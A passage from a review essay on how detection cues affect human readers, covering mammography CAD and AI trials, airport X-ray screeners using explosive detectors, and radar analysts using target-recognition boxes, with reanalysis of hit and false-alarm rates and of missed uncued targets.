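American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so US comparisons are closer to a test of CAD against no CAD. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reports that a team led by Joshua Fenton found in 2007 that CAD reduced accuracy by producing more false positives. The team studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, and seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time.

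*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. By then, radiologists had more experience with CAD.

| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, with CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
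| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Readers' hit rate | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Readers' false-alarm rate | 9.8% | 12.8% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At the seven facilities, radiologists recalled many more women after adopting CAD, and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. The rise in the hit rate was not statistically significant. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of about 2.1 both before and after adoption, and a criterion that fell from 0.22 to 0.07. CAD seems to have made these radiologists more willing to recall women without making them better at recognising cancer. Fenton's team found lower overall accuracy with CAD, but that result also relies on comparisons between facilities, which differed in their patients and staff.

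Lehman and colleagues found no overall benefit from CAD and no rise in recalls. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without it, the hit rate was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference.

Lehman and colleagues cite evidence that readers overlook more cancers when CAD fails to mark them, but they did not record which cancers CAD marked. Missing marks probably can't explain the whole difference in hit rate. If CAD marked 80% to 90% of the cancers and had no effect on how often readers found those, the hit rate on the rest would have to fall by 32 to 63 percentage points to account for the difference. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup and note that radiologists may have used CAD on harder mammograms. The unaided readings probably included only about 230 cancers.

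### Why gains in test sets did not carry over

Lehman and colleagues trace the early optimism about CAD to laboratory studies of how many cancers it marked on selected mammograms. But a woman benefits only if the radiologist acts on the mark. Even on the most optimistic estimate, that CAD increases the number of cancers found by a fifth, it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the one mark that revealed the extra cancer and dismiss nearly all the others, which is much harder than in a test set with many cancers.

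In some early clinical studies, radiologists recorded an opinion without CAD and then reconsidered it with the CAD marks. This design counts the additional cancers found with the marks, but not any missed because of a less careful first search.

Lehman and colleagues also found that radiologists using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ (1.2 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it), but did not find more cases of invasive cancer. The benefit of detecting ductal carcinoma in situ is less certain because it is confined to the milk ducts and some cases would never have become dangerous. A test set that counts every cancer equally hides this difference, just as a total count of vehicles would hide the fact that a detector found extra trucks but no extra launchers.

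### The Swedish MASAI trial

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the arrangement, which combined sorting, early cues and late cues:

- **Before reading:** The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.
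- **During reading:** Radiologists could see the score in their list of cases and beside the images.
- **At the end of reading:** For scores of 8 to 10, radiologists could switch on marks around suspicious places, each with its own score. The instructions were to do this only after reading the images. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 had no marks.

The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women, so they were not simply following the software's flags.

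*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) presents the final results, on interval cancers.

| | Two readers, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
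| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Hit rate, counting interval cancers | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers while doing 44% fewer readings. This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any study of older CAD provides. But the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 instead of 93), compared with 76 more cancers found at screening. This fall was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

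The higher hit rate comes mostly from the extra cancers found. Some of these would presumably have been found at a later screening, and perhaps some would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is a good sign, but longer follow-up is needed to show how much women benefited from earlier detection.

The benefit may have grown during the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting the interim counts from the final totals implies that AI increased detection by roughly 60% among the remaining women, but this estimate rests on only about 150 cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the software and came to trust it. Greater trust could also make them less careful with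 low-scoring examinations.

### The German PRAIM study

The PRAIM study followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, where two radiologists read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gave two kinds of cue. It tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the case list, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the images. It also prepared an alert for about 1.5% of examinations. The alert appeared, with the suspicious area marked, only if the radiologist had judged the images clear.

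With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). At least half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ. The alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times and found cancer in 204 of those cases. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second radiologist might have found some.

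Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither cue. The study did not measure reading times without AI, so part of the difference may be because the images tagged "normal" were easier to read.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so the study was not randomised. Some used the AI for examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and their result held under several methods, but it is still weaker evidence than MASAI's.

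### Do these results refute the reader studies?

As the break-even formula implies, a large total gain can hide a loss on uncued cancers if the software misses few of the cancers readers would find. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87% of cancers found at ordinary screening. If the same was true in Sweden, about 34 of the 262 cancers found without AI would have scored below 10.

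In the 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, readers using the software missed nearly half of the cancers that it had failed to mark and they had found unaided. The same proportion in MASAI would be about 15 cancers, and the observed total would still result if readers found 91 more cancers elsewhere. This estimate counts too many cancers as having no cue, since examinations scoring 8 or 9 could also carry marks.

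The MASAI team has not yet reported how radiologists performed on low-scoring examinations with and without the score in view, a comparison that would settle the matter. Kristina Lång, one of the trial's leaders, told AuntMinnieEurope (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*) that the team is running the same software on the control group's mammograms, which will make the comparison possible.

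PRAIM comes closest to reporting uncued cancers separately, because the software scored every examination whether or not a radiologist used it.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | Read with AI | Read without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists using the AI found cancer on these examinations a little over half as often as the other group. At that group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The difference is on the border of statistical significance, and these counts are unadjusted. Radiologists may have moved the more worrying "normal" examinations to their other software, which would produce the same pattern. They also recalled slightly more of these women when using the AI, which does not suggest the tag made them more reluctant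 to report. The figures raise concern about harm but do not prove it.

Even if the tag caused the whole loss, 16 cancers is few compared with the 204 found after an accepted alert. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, the gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. That calculation covers only cancers that someone found. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so nobody knows how many others readers missed because of the tag.

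By contrast, one study of older CAD, by Gilbert, McGee and colleagues, concluded that missing prompts did no harm. A single reader re-examined mammograms with CAD and recalled 29 unprompted cancers, 21 of which had originally been found only after the screening. But that number alone does not show how many the reader would have found without CAD.

The trials are therefore compatible with the reader studies. They show that good software can bring a net benefit in ordinary screening, which test sets full of software errors cannot measure. The reader studies examine the small group of cancers that software misses, which the trials mostly do not report separately. Better software may still leave the hardest cancers uncued. In the Norwegian study, a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers given that score stayed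 at about 45%.

### Separating cues from sorting and staffing

MASAI combined a change in the number of readers with a risk score, marks on the images and instructions for handling the most suspicious cases, so the total gain cannot be divided among these changes. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists stricter where cancer was unlikely and more willing to recall where it was likely, as in the contingent-criterion model. The trial did not test whether radiologists shifted their criteria as intended, looked longer at high-scoring images or noticed more because of the marks.

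Software can also help without showing readers any cues while they search. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results and the software could send a case to a joint review. Eisemann and colleagues cite a 4% rise in detection in that study when the AI replaced one of two readers. Because the radiologists saw no marks, the absence of a mark could not influence their first reading. MASAI's larger gain might come from its visible scores and marks, but the two studies also used different software.

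Detection can rise after CAD is introduced even if its marks contribute nothing. A Spanish programme found 5.25 cancers per 1,000 women with two readers and 6.1 after switching to one reader with CAD, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD with single reader works for breast screening, Spanish say*, no reader reported that CAD had pointed out a cancer they had not already seen.

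A trial could isolate the effect of the cues by randomly hiding the scores and marks on some examinations while keeping the sorting and the number of readers the same. It would have to be very large to measure the effect on uncued cancers. In PRAIM, examinations tagged "normal" yielded only 45 cancers among nearly half a million women.

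## Experiments with airport X-ray screeners

Airport screeners search cabin bags for guns, knives and bombs, but in most experiments with working screeners, the detectors are designed to detect only explosives. An uncued target can therefore be a bomb that the detector missed or a weapon it was not designed to find. Similarly, a vehicle detector does not mark trenches. Most of these experiments come from one Swiss research group, which uses simulated detectors and realistic X-ray images of bags.

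### From X-ray to alarm

Modern machines scan each bag at several X-ray energies. As *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (2020) explains, this lets them estimate the density and effective atomic number of the objects inside, which together indicate what the objects are made of. When part of the bag resembles an explosive closely enough to pass a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and draws a red frame around that part of the image. Many machines show the bag from two angles, and newer ones use computed tomography (CT) to build a three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate.

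An airport can handle alarms in two ways. With on-screen clearing, the screener inspects the framed area and decides whether the bag needs a search. With an automatic decision, every bag with an alarm goes to a second officer, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Most countries use the automatic decision, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Zurich research centre that took part in much of this work.

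On-screen clearing exists because detectors raise so many false alarms. The two-view detectors that meet the relevant European standard find 75% to 90% of explosives but also raise alarms on 6% to 20% of harmless bags. Opening a fifth of all bags would cause long queues. But with on-screen clearing, a correct alarm is useful only if the screener accepts it.

### Correct alarms that screeners dismissed

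*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared automatic decision and on-screen clearing with no detector, using screeners from two international airports. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs, so the detector helped them only with bare explosives, which have no detonator, battery or wires. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job find both. Automatic decision gave better detection than on-screen clearing, with slightly more false alarms.

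Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, then tested 122 screeners with three simulated detectors and on-screen clearing. The first resembled detectors in use at the time, the second had a stricter threshold, and the third simulated using the first detector on only a quarter of the bags. The last column of the table applies the same hit and false-alarm rates to a checkpoint where 1% to 2% of images contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for tests.

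| Detector's hit rate | Detector's false-alarm rate | Cue precision in the experiment | Alarms that screeners accepted | Cue precision at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% | 4–8% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% | 11–20% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% | 4–8% |

Screeners using the first detector dismissed about half of its correct alarms on bare explosives. Even if they had found every bare explosive the detector missed, they would have found only about 57% of them, while the detector alone marked 86%. The researchers call this a cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms stop acting on true ones.

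The dismissed explosives are better evidence of this effect than the close match between precision and the share of alarms accepted, because a screener who never made a mistake would also produce that match. Distrust may not be the only reason screeners dismissed the explosives, however. They accepted more of the alarms on complete bombs, probably because they could recognise the wires and detonator for themselves. A bare explosive often looks like a harmless lump of organic material, so looking inside the frame does little to confirm the alarm. An analyst would have the same difficulty with a detector that relied on infrared or radar measurements not visible in the displayed image.

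Screeners did not dismiss alarms at random. They cleared most of the first detector's false alarms, so their own false-alarm rate was similar with all three detectors and only slightly higher than without one. But missing an explosive is far worse than searching a harmless bag. By the contingent-criterion formula, a screener who cannot tell from the image whether an alarm is correct should accept it if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a needless search. At checkpoint precision, that figure rises to between 11 and 23 for the first detector. (Real bombs are far rarer than simulated ones, so this describes the task on which airports test screeners, not the actual risk to a flight.)

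CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm for a search if the detector's precision is below 50%. At checkpoint prevalence, even a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would fall below that threshold, with a precision of at most 27%. Computer simulations suggest that airports could search about 5% of bags without extra staff, so the advice is much more practical with this detector than with one that raises alarms on 20% of harmless bags.

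### Bombs hidden in electronic devices

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger studied a harder task in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (2022). All the weapons were inside laptops or other electrical devices, which hid the parts of a bomb that screeners learn to recognise. The results cover 98 screeners, who each judged 384 images, including 16 with bombs. The detector framed 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images, for a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9%.

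One group saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them packed in bags. (A third group saw the trays without a detector.) The first four rows below come from the published results, and the others follow from those. The last two rows also depend on the assumption that an automatic search would not change how screeners judged unframed images.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
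| Framed bombs dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unframed bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| False frames accepted | 13% | 8% |
| Unframed harmless images rejected | 9% | 3% |
| **On-screen clearing:** bombs found | 54% | 39% |
| Harmless images rejected | 9% | 4% |
| **Automatic search after every alarm:** bombs found | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless images rejected | 18% | 13% |

Screeners who saw framed trays found more bombs than the group without a detector but also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, so some of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to reject trays. This readiness also seems to explain much of the difference between trays and bags. Screeners found fewer bombs in packed bags but also rejected fewer harmless ones, and the signal detection formulas give a similar d′ for both groups.

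Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most of the unframed bombs because they relied too much on the detector. The evidence for this is weak. Each screener saw only four unframed bombs, and the results do not show how often the group without a detector found those four. The bombs were also hard to find in general.

The absence of a frame was also strong evidence that an image was safe, since the odds of a bomb were about 27 times as high with a frame as without one. If the screeners who saw trays had discriminated no better but had adjusted perfectly to the frames, they would have found roughly 78% of the bombs instead of 54%, with the same number of false alarms, but they would have missed about 80% of the unframed bombs instead of 60%. This calculation is rough because it uses group averages and counts false alarms from suspected guns and knives, but it suggests that screeners'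 main error was giving too little weight to the frames rather than too much weight to their absence.

The detector did not affect how well screeners found guns and knives. But none of the images with a gun or knife had a frame, so this experiment could not show whether a frame in the wrong place would distract screeners from another weapon.

### A false frame beside a knife

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. They analysed results from 99 of the 112 screeners who took part. Each screener judged 534 images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The detector drew a frame around 48 of the bombs and made 32 false alarms, for a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 7%.

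For one group, all the false frames were on harmless bags. For a second, they were all on bags that held a gun or knife, but around the wrong part of the bag. A third group saw an equal number of each kind. The detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower in the two groups with misplaced frames than in the first group. The difference was smaller for guns, which are easier to find.

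Misplaced frames may have distracted screeners from the knives, but the comparison does not establish this. In the third group, 8 of the 32 knives had a misplaced frame, compared with 16 in the second. If the frames affected only the bags they appeared on, an 8-point overall loss would require a loss of about 32 points on those bags in the third group and 16 points in the second. The third group also found fewer guns than the first. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a mixture of errors is harder to adapt to, because a false frame does not reliably mean that another weapon is present. The groups may also have differed in skill. Comparing detection of knives with and without a misplaced frame within each group would help separate these explanations.

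Response times did not differ measurably between the groups, so there is no sign that misplaced frames made screeners stop searching early. The harm could still be greater at a real checkpoint, where weapons are much rarer than in this experiment, in which 24% of images contained one.

The scoring may exaggerate the practical harm, however. Screeners had to click on the weapon, so anyone who rejected a bag because of the false frame got no credit for the knife. At an airport, a second officer would open that bag and might find it. If an analyst mistakes a boxed shed for a vehicle and reports it, there is no similar safeguard, because the report does not prompt anyone to search the rest of the scene.

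Screeners in all three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. To reach those totals, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the unframed bombs, even if they accepted every correct frame. In the 2022 experiment, screeners found only 18% to 40% of the unframed bombs. The most likely reason for the difference is that the bombs in the later experiment were not hidden inside electronic devices, so their components were easier to recognise. The miss rate for uncued targets therefore depends heavily on how well people can recognise them without help.

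Detectors that recognise guns and knives by shape are becoming available, according to CASRA's description of its research. *From Data to Detection* (European Union, 2026), a report on weapons detection in X-ray and CT images, describes a large reference library of X-ray data for training and testing such software as a strategic asset. If detectors frame most knives, screeners may begin to treat a missing frame as evidence that a bag contains no knife. The experiments described above could not show this effect because their detectors did not search for knives.

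### Cues that point and cues that only warn

A direct cue, such as a frame, marks a place in the image, while an indirect cue only warns that the bag may contain a target. Goh's 2005 thesis, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, compared the two using luggage-screening aids of differing reliability. In a related experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, students searched greyscale X-rays for knives with direct cues. Huegli and colleagues report that the cues helped, especially when they were usually right, but that students missed most of the knives when the cue was in the wrong place.

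This loss is much larger than the one among professional screeners in 2025. The students had less training, and their images lacked the colours that make weapons stand out on modern displays. Their detector was also supposed to find knives, so they may have mistaken a cued item elsewhere in the image for the knife they were searching for. The professionals knew that a red frame marked possible explosives and that they still had to look for knives themselves.

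An indirect cue cannot draw the eye to the wrong place, but the reader still has to find the target. In Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley's *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), the aid only displayed text stating whether a coloured X-ray contained a knife, and it was right 93% of the time. Across three experiments, the researchers varied when the text appeared, how certain participants were about what the target looked like, and how common knives were.

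Performance stayed about the same and came closest to the least efficient model considered, in which people defer to the aid half the time. Suppose someone judges 80% of bags correctly alone, half the bags contain a knife, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Deferring to this aid half the time would raise the score to about 87%. Always following the aid would give 93%, and combining both judgments in the best possible way would give about 94%. People who use an accurate aid this way do better than they would alone but worse than the aid would. Participants also fell further short of the best possible performance than people in Bartlett and McCarley's earlier task with coloured dots.

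*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) seems to give a more encouraging result. Eighteen graduate students searched subway baggage images, 30% of which contained a forbidden item. The software labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe" and drew a red rectangle around anything it detected. It was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of the images, depending on the group. With these plain labels, the students' d′ was higher than the software's by about 70%, 41% and 11% respectively.

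However, Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the software, which makes it easier to find that people with software outperform the software alone. The study also had no unaided condition, so the students might have beaten the weaker versions without help. When the labels also showed the software's confidence, students with the most accurate version had a d′ of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. That group had just six people, so this is weak evidence against graded warnings.

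Students using the most accurate version were willing to let it hide the images it labelled "Safe". But that version missed 3 of every 30 forbidden items, and students would never see those items if the images were hidden. Students using the least accurate version found this arrangement unacceptable and felt they had to check every "Safe" image.

### Fictional threats and covert tests

Airports can measure misses more directly than most organisations that search images. Threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. Airports typically do this to 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners therefore see weapons more often, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and they get feedback that they would almost never get from real threats.

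In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, Buser (2023) analysed about 1.2 million projections of fictional threats onto X-ray images of bags, involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, and screeners saw an average of 345 every six months. In the first six months, 92 projections per screener were enough to rank screeners with moderate reliability. By the last six months, it took 205, because screeners had improved and differed less from one another.

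The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79.5% of 1,194 tests. Those who had caught more fictional threats did better in covert tests, so the projected images measure at least some of the skill needed to find real objects. However, Buser cites research that judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Screeners may recognise some of them by flaws in the image rather than by the weapon.

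Researchers can also use projected threats to measure how performance changes during a shift. In a four-month field study, Buser and her co-workers let 22 screeners screen bags for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they were judging many images per minute. They also sent fewer bags to be searched as time passed, however busy they were. This suggests they became more reluctant to reject bags, rather than less able to recognise weapons.

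The results for projected threats and covert tests in this work do not separate items that a detector had framed from items it had missed, so they do not show whether detectors make screeners miss more of the unframed items. Airports could test this by projecting fictional bombs and randomly choosing which ones to frame. They would get an answer far sooner than a mammography clinic could, since this one airport recorded about 800 projected threats a day. An imagery unit could run a similar test by adding realistic vehicles to real scenes and boxing only some of them, provided that it removed the fictional vehicles before anyone acted on the reports.

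## Experiments with aerial and radar imagery

Experiments with military imagery are few and small, and most scored cued and uncued targets together. The two closest to an analyst's job both used synthetic aperture radar. The one by See and colleagues tested a real detector without trained analysts, and the other gave trained analysts a simulated detector.

### Four boxes on every radar image

See and colleagues tested 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with radar images. In a session of about 90 minutes, each volunteer searched the 180 images for the launcher twice, once with four boxes and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A click was correct if it landed within about a launcher's length of the launcher's centre.

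The detector could find bright clusters, but it was incomplete because its final stage, which would have separated vehicles from clutter, lacked the training images it needed. The researchers also chose the images so that the boxes missed all three vehicles in exactly a third of them. The 67% hit rate therefore doesn't measure how often the detector would ordinarily find a launcher.

The boxes did not change average accuracy (79%) or average time (about 5.5 seconds). See and colleagues also concluded that accuracy was worse with four wrong boxes (71%) than with none, but their figure for "no boxes" covers all 180 images, not just the 60 on which every box was wrong. Their breakdown by terrain has the same flaw.

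| Launcher located | No boxes, all images | Boxes on no vehicle | Boxes on launcher and similar truck | Boxes on all three vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 100% | 95% | 86% |
| Beside a treeline | 80% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Among scattered trees | 63% | 51% | 53% | 82% |
| Average | 79% | 71% | 80% | 88% |

The images in the three groups probably differed in difficulty, which would explain at least some of the differences between columns. On open ground, observers found the launcher every time when the boxes were all wrong, but only 86% of the time when all three vehicles had a box. If the boxes caused that whole difference, correct boxes made observers worse at finding the launcher, which is less likely.

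On each kind of terrain, the three columns with boxes average within 3 points of the column without. This could happen if the boxes had no effect and some images were harder than others, or if the boxes did harm on a third of the images and an equal amount of good on the rest. A vehicle with a faint echo is hard for both detector and observer to find, so difficulty probably explains at least part of the low score.

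Repeated pictures may have made the groups even less comparable. The researchers had only 87 original images and 11 mirrored copies to fill 180 places, so many pictures must have appeared more than once in each half of the session. A few hard pictures could have lowered the scores for a whole group. Among scattered trees, the observers' scores had a standard deviation of 29 points when boxes were in use but none marked a vehicle, compared with 10 points when boxes were not in use. The wider spread would be expected if each observer's score in that group depended on a handful of repeated pictures, though observers may also have differed in how much they trusted the boxes.

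Observers also took longer when every box was wrong (8.3 seconds, compared with 5.5 for all images without boxes), but differences in difficulty could explain this too.

The boxes had a clearer effect on confidence, which rose from an average of 4.1 without them to 4.4 with them, although accuracy did not change. Among scattered trees, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. When the boxes there marked both the launcher and the similar truck, observers picked the launcher 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed between the two, yet their confidence still averaged 4.3.

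See and colleagues regard the extra confidence as a benefit, because operators need to trust their own decisions. That is true if observers had underrated themselves before, but a six-point scale cannot show whether they had. Other people also use an analyst's stated confidence to judge how far to rely on a report. If boxes raise that confidence without making the analyst right more often, a commander could act on a doubtful identification.

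### Expert analysts who knew the cue precision

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The researchers placed radar images of real objects on background scenes, in arrangements based on military doctrine. Each scene had 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and analysts marked every object they thought was a target.

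Red rectangles imitated a detector's cues. Cue precision was 80%, 50% or 33%, and the analysts knew which level applied. They viewed 12 scenes at each level, along with mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles. The criterion values and the last column in this table come from applying the signal detection formulas to the average hit and false-alarm rates.

| Cue precision | Analysts' hit rate, with and without cues | Analysts' false-alarm rate, with and without | Criterion c, with and without | Change in d′, from the published d′ values | Change in d′, from the average rates |
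|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% and 58% | 27% and 18% | 0.03 and 0.37 | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 23% and 24% | 0.12 and 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 33% | 52% and 66% | 21% and 26% | 0.38 and 0.12 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

Analysts found more targets and raised more false alarms with precise cues, while both rates fell with imprecise cues. Setter and colleagues concluded that the cues changed only the analysts' criterion for reporting a target, not their ability to tell targets from other objects, since the changes in d′ were close to zero and did not depend significantly on cue precision.

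The paper's table does not clearly support that conclusion. It lists the changes in d′ as −0.208, +0.062 and −0.251, but subtracting the values without cues from the values with cues reverses all three signs.

The row for 33% precision may contain a second mistake. The table gives a d′ of 1.33 with cues and 1.08 without, while the average rates imply 0.87 with cues and 1.06 without. An average of individual d′ values can differ from the d′ calculated from average rates, and the published values are higher throughout. But this is the only row where the two methods give clearly different answers about which condition was better. If the researchers swapped the two values, the −0.251 is correct and only the other two signs are wrong.

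In that case, the change in d′ goes from +0.21 to −0.06 to −0.25 as the cues become less precise. Good cues would have made analysts slightly better at recognising targets, and poor cues slightly worse. A drop of 0.25 would lower a neutral analyst's hit rate by about 4 percentage points and raise the false-alarm rate by about the same amount. If the values are in the right columns, there is no such trend, but two of the three changes are too large to call zero. With only 12 analysts, a statistically non-significant result does not rule out either pattern.

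The change in criterion is better established, though its size is also uncertain. Without cues, analysts found 58% of the targets in the scenes paired with the most precise detector, compared with 69% and 66% in the other two sets. They also raised fewer false alarms in those scenes, so they seem to have been more cautious rather than less able. The sets alternated, and the analysts may have demanded more evidence when they had to work without a detector they had just found useful. If so, part of the 13-point gain from precise cues came from a lowered detection rate without cues.

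Analysts reasonably accepted more cues when they knew that most were correct. Their response to the least precise detector is harder to justify. They could have ignored it and kept their unaided hit rate of 66%, but they found only 52% of targets, while their false-alarm rate fell by just 5 percentage points. For anyone looking for missile launchers, the additional misses would outweigh the reduction in false alarms.

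Setter and colleagues recommend giving analysts valid estimates of a detector's reliability. Their experiment is consistent with that advice but did not test it, because every group received this information. They also suggest that a detector could report its confidence in each object, so that analysts would relax their criterion only where the detector was likely to be right.

The main problem for uncued targets is that the published rates combine objects with and without rectangles, and the paper does not give the share of targets that had one. The fall from 66% to 52% could mean that analysts dismissed correct rectangles, overlooked targets outside them, or both. This is the only one of these experiments known to have tested working radar analysts with and without cues, and it does not show what happens to the targets a detector misses.

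### How many false boxes are too many

Earlier experiments, which See and colleagues review, mostly tested how accurate a detector had to be before it was useful. In 1980, Fulkerson had observers search radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions. The true target always had a cue, accompanied by one, four or eight false ones. Observers did significantly better with cues than without them only when there was one false cue, although their results with one and four false cues did not differ significantly. They found more than four distracting, but were also uneasy when there were very few.

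Jauer and co-workers (1986) tested an automatic screener on radar images in a simulated mission. Operators working without it designated 67% of targets correctly. The screener made no difference when it gave three false alarms per image, but the figure rose to 90% with one false alarm per image and 93% with none. They recommended aiming for no more than one false alarm per image.

Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked people to rate the tactical value of 16 simulated detectors that marked infrared images. Only two scored above 50 out of 100. These detectors found 70% or 90% of targets and made at most one false alarm per image. In a follow-up, a better hit rate raised the ratings, but reducing false alarms further did not. However, these ratings are opinions, and people can value a detector that doesn't improve their performance.

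These results fit a limit of one false alarm per image better than the limit of four that See and colleagues adopted. If only the launcher counts as a target, See and colleagues' display always had three or four false boxes, about the level at which Jauer and co-workers found no benefit. That may be one reason the boxes did not improve average accuracy.

A limit on boxes per image is also hard to apply to other imagery, because images cover different amounts of ground. Four boxes in each of See and colleagues' 600-metre images is equivalent to roughly 1,000 boxes in a scene 10 kilometres on each side. An analyst would have to check far more boxes for each target in the larger scene unless targets were as dense there as in the smaller images.

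Fulkerson's experiment could not measure misses of uncued targets because the detector cued every target. Its hit rate in the break-even formula was therefore 100%, so any harm to uncued targets adds nothing to the total. Several experiments on recognising ships in infrared images also did not measure these misses, because the software suggested a name for a ship already in view and people only had to decide whether to accept it.

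Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) showed people seven to ten black silhouettes on a distorted background, about half of them targets. The simulated detector marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People always did better with the detector than without it, and best with the version that marked fewer non-targets. But there was on average less than one unmarked target in every two scenes, so missing many more of these would hardly have changed the overall score. A follow-up by Entin and Entin found that decisions took about 25% longer with the aid, possibly because people spent time opening the extra information it offered.

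These early studies suggest that cues are most useful when the imagery is difficult. In Adams's (1991) study of ship recognition, an accurate aid helped most when the images were badly distorted. See and colleagues likewise argue that reliable cues help most in heavy clutter. That is reasonable, since people have little room to improve on targets they already find. But clutter also makes a detector more likely to fail, so it may supply the fewest correct boxes where analysts most need them.

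### An important target without a cue

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, included some important targets that people did not expect. Eight civilians and eight military personnel stood in a virtual-reality room and searched computer-generated hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into a marker once the target was in view. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to report before anything else.

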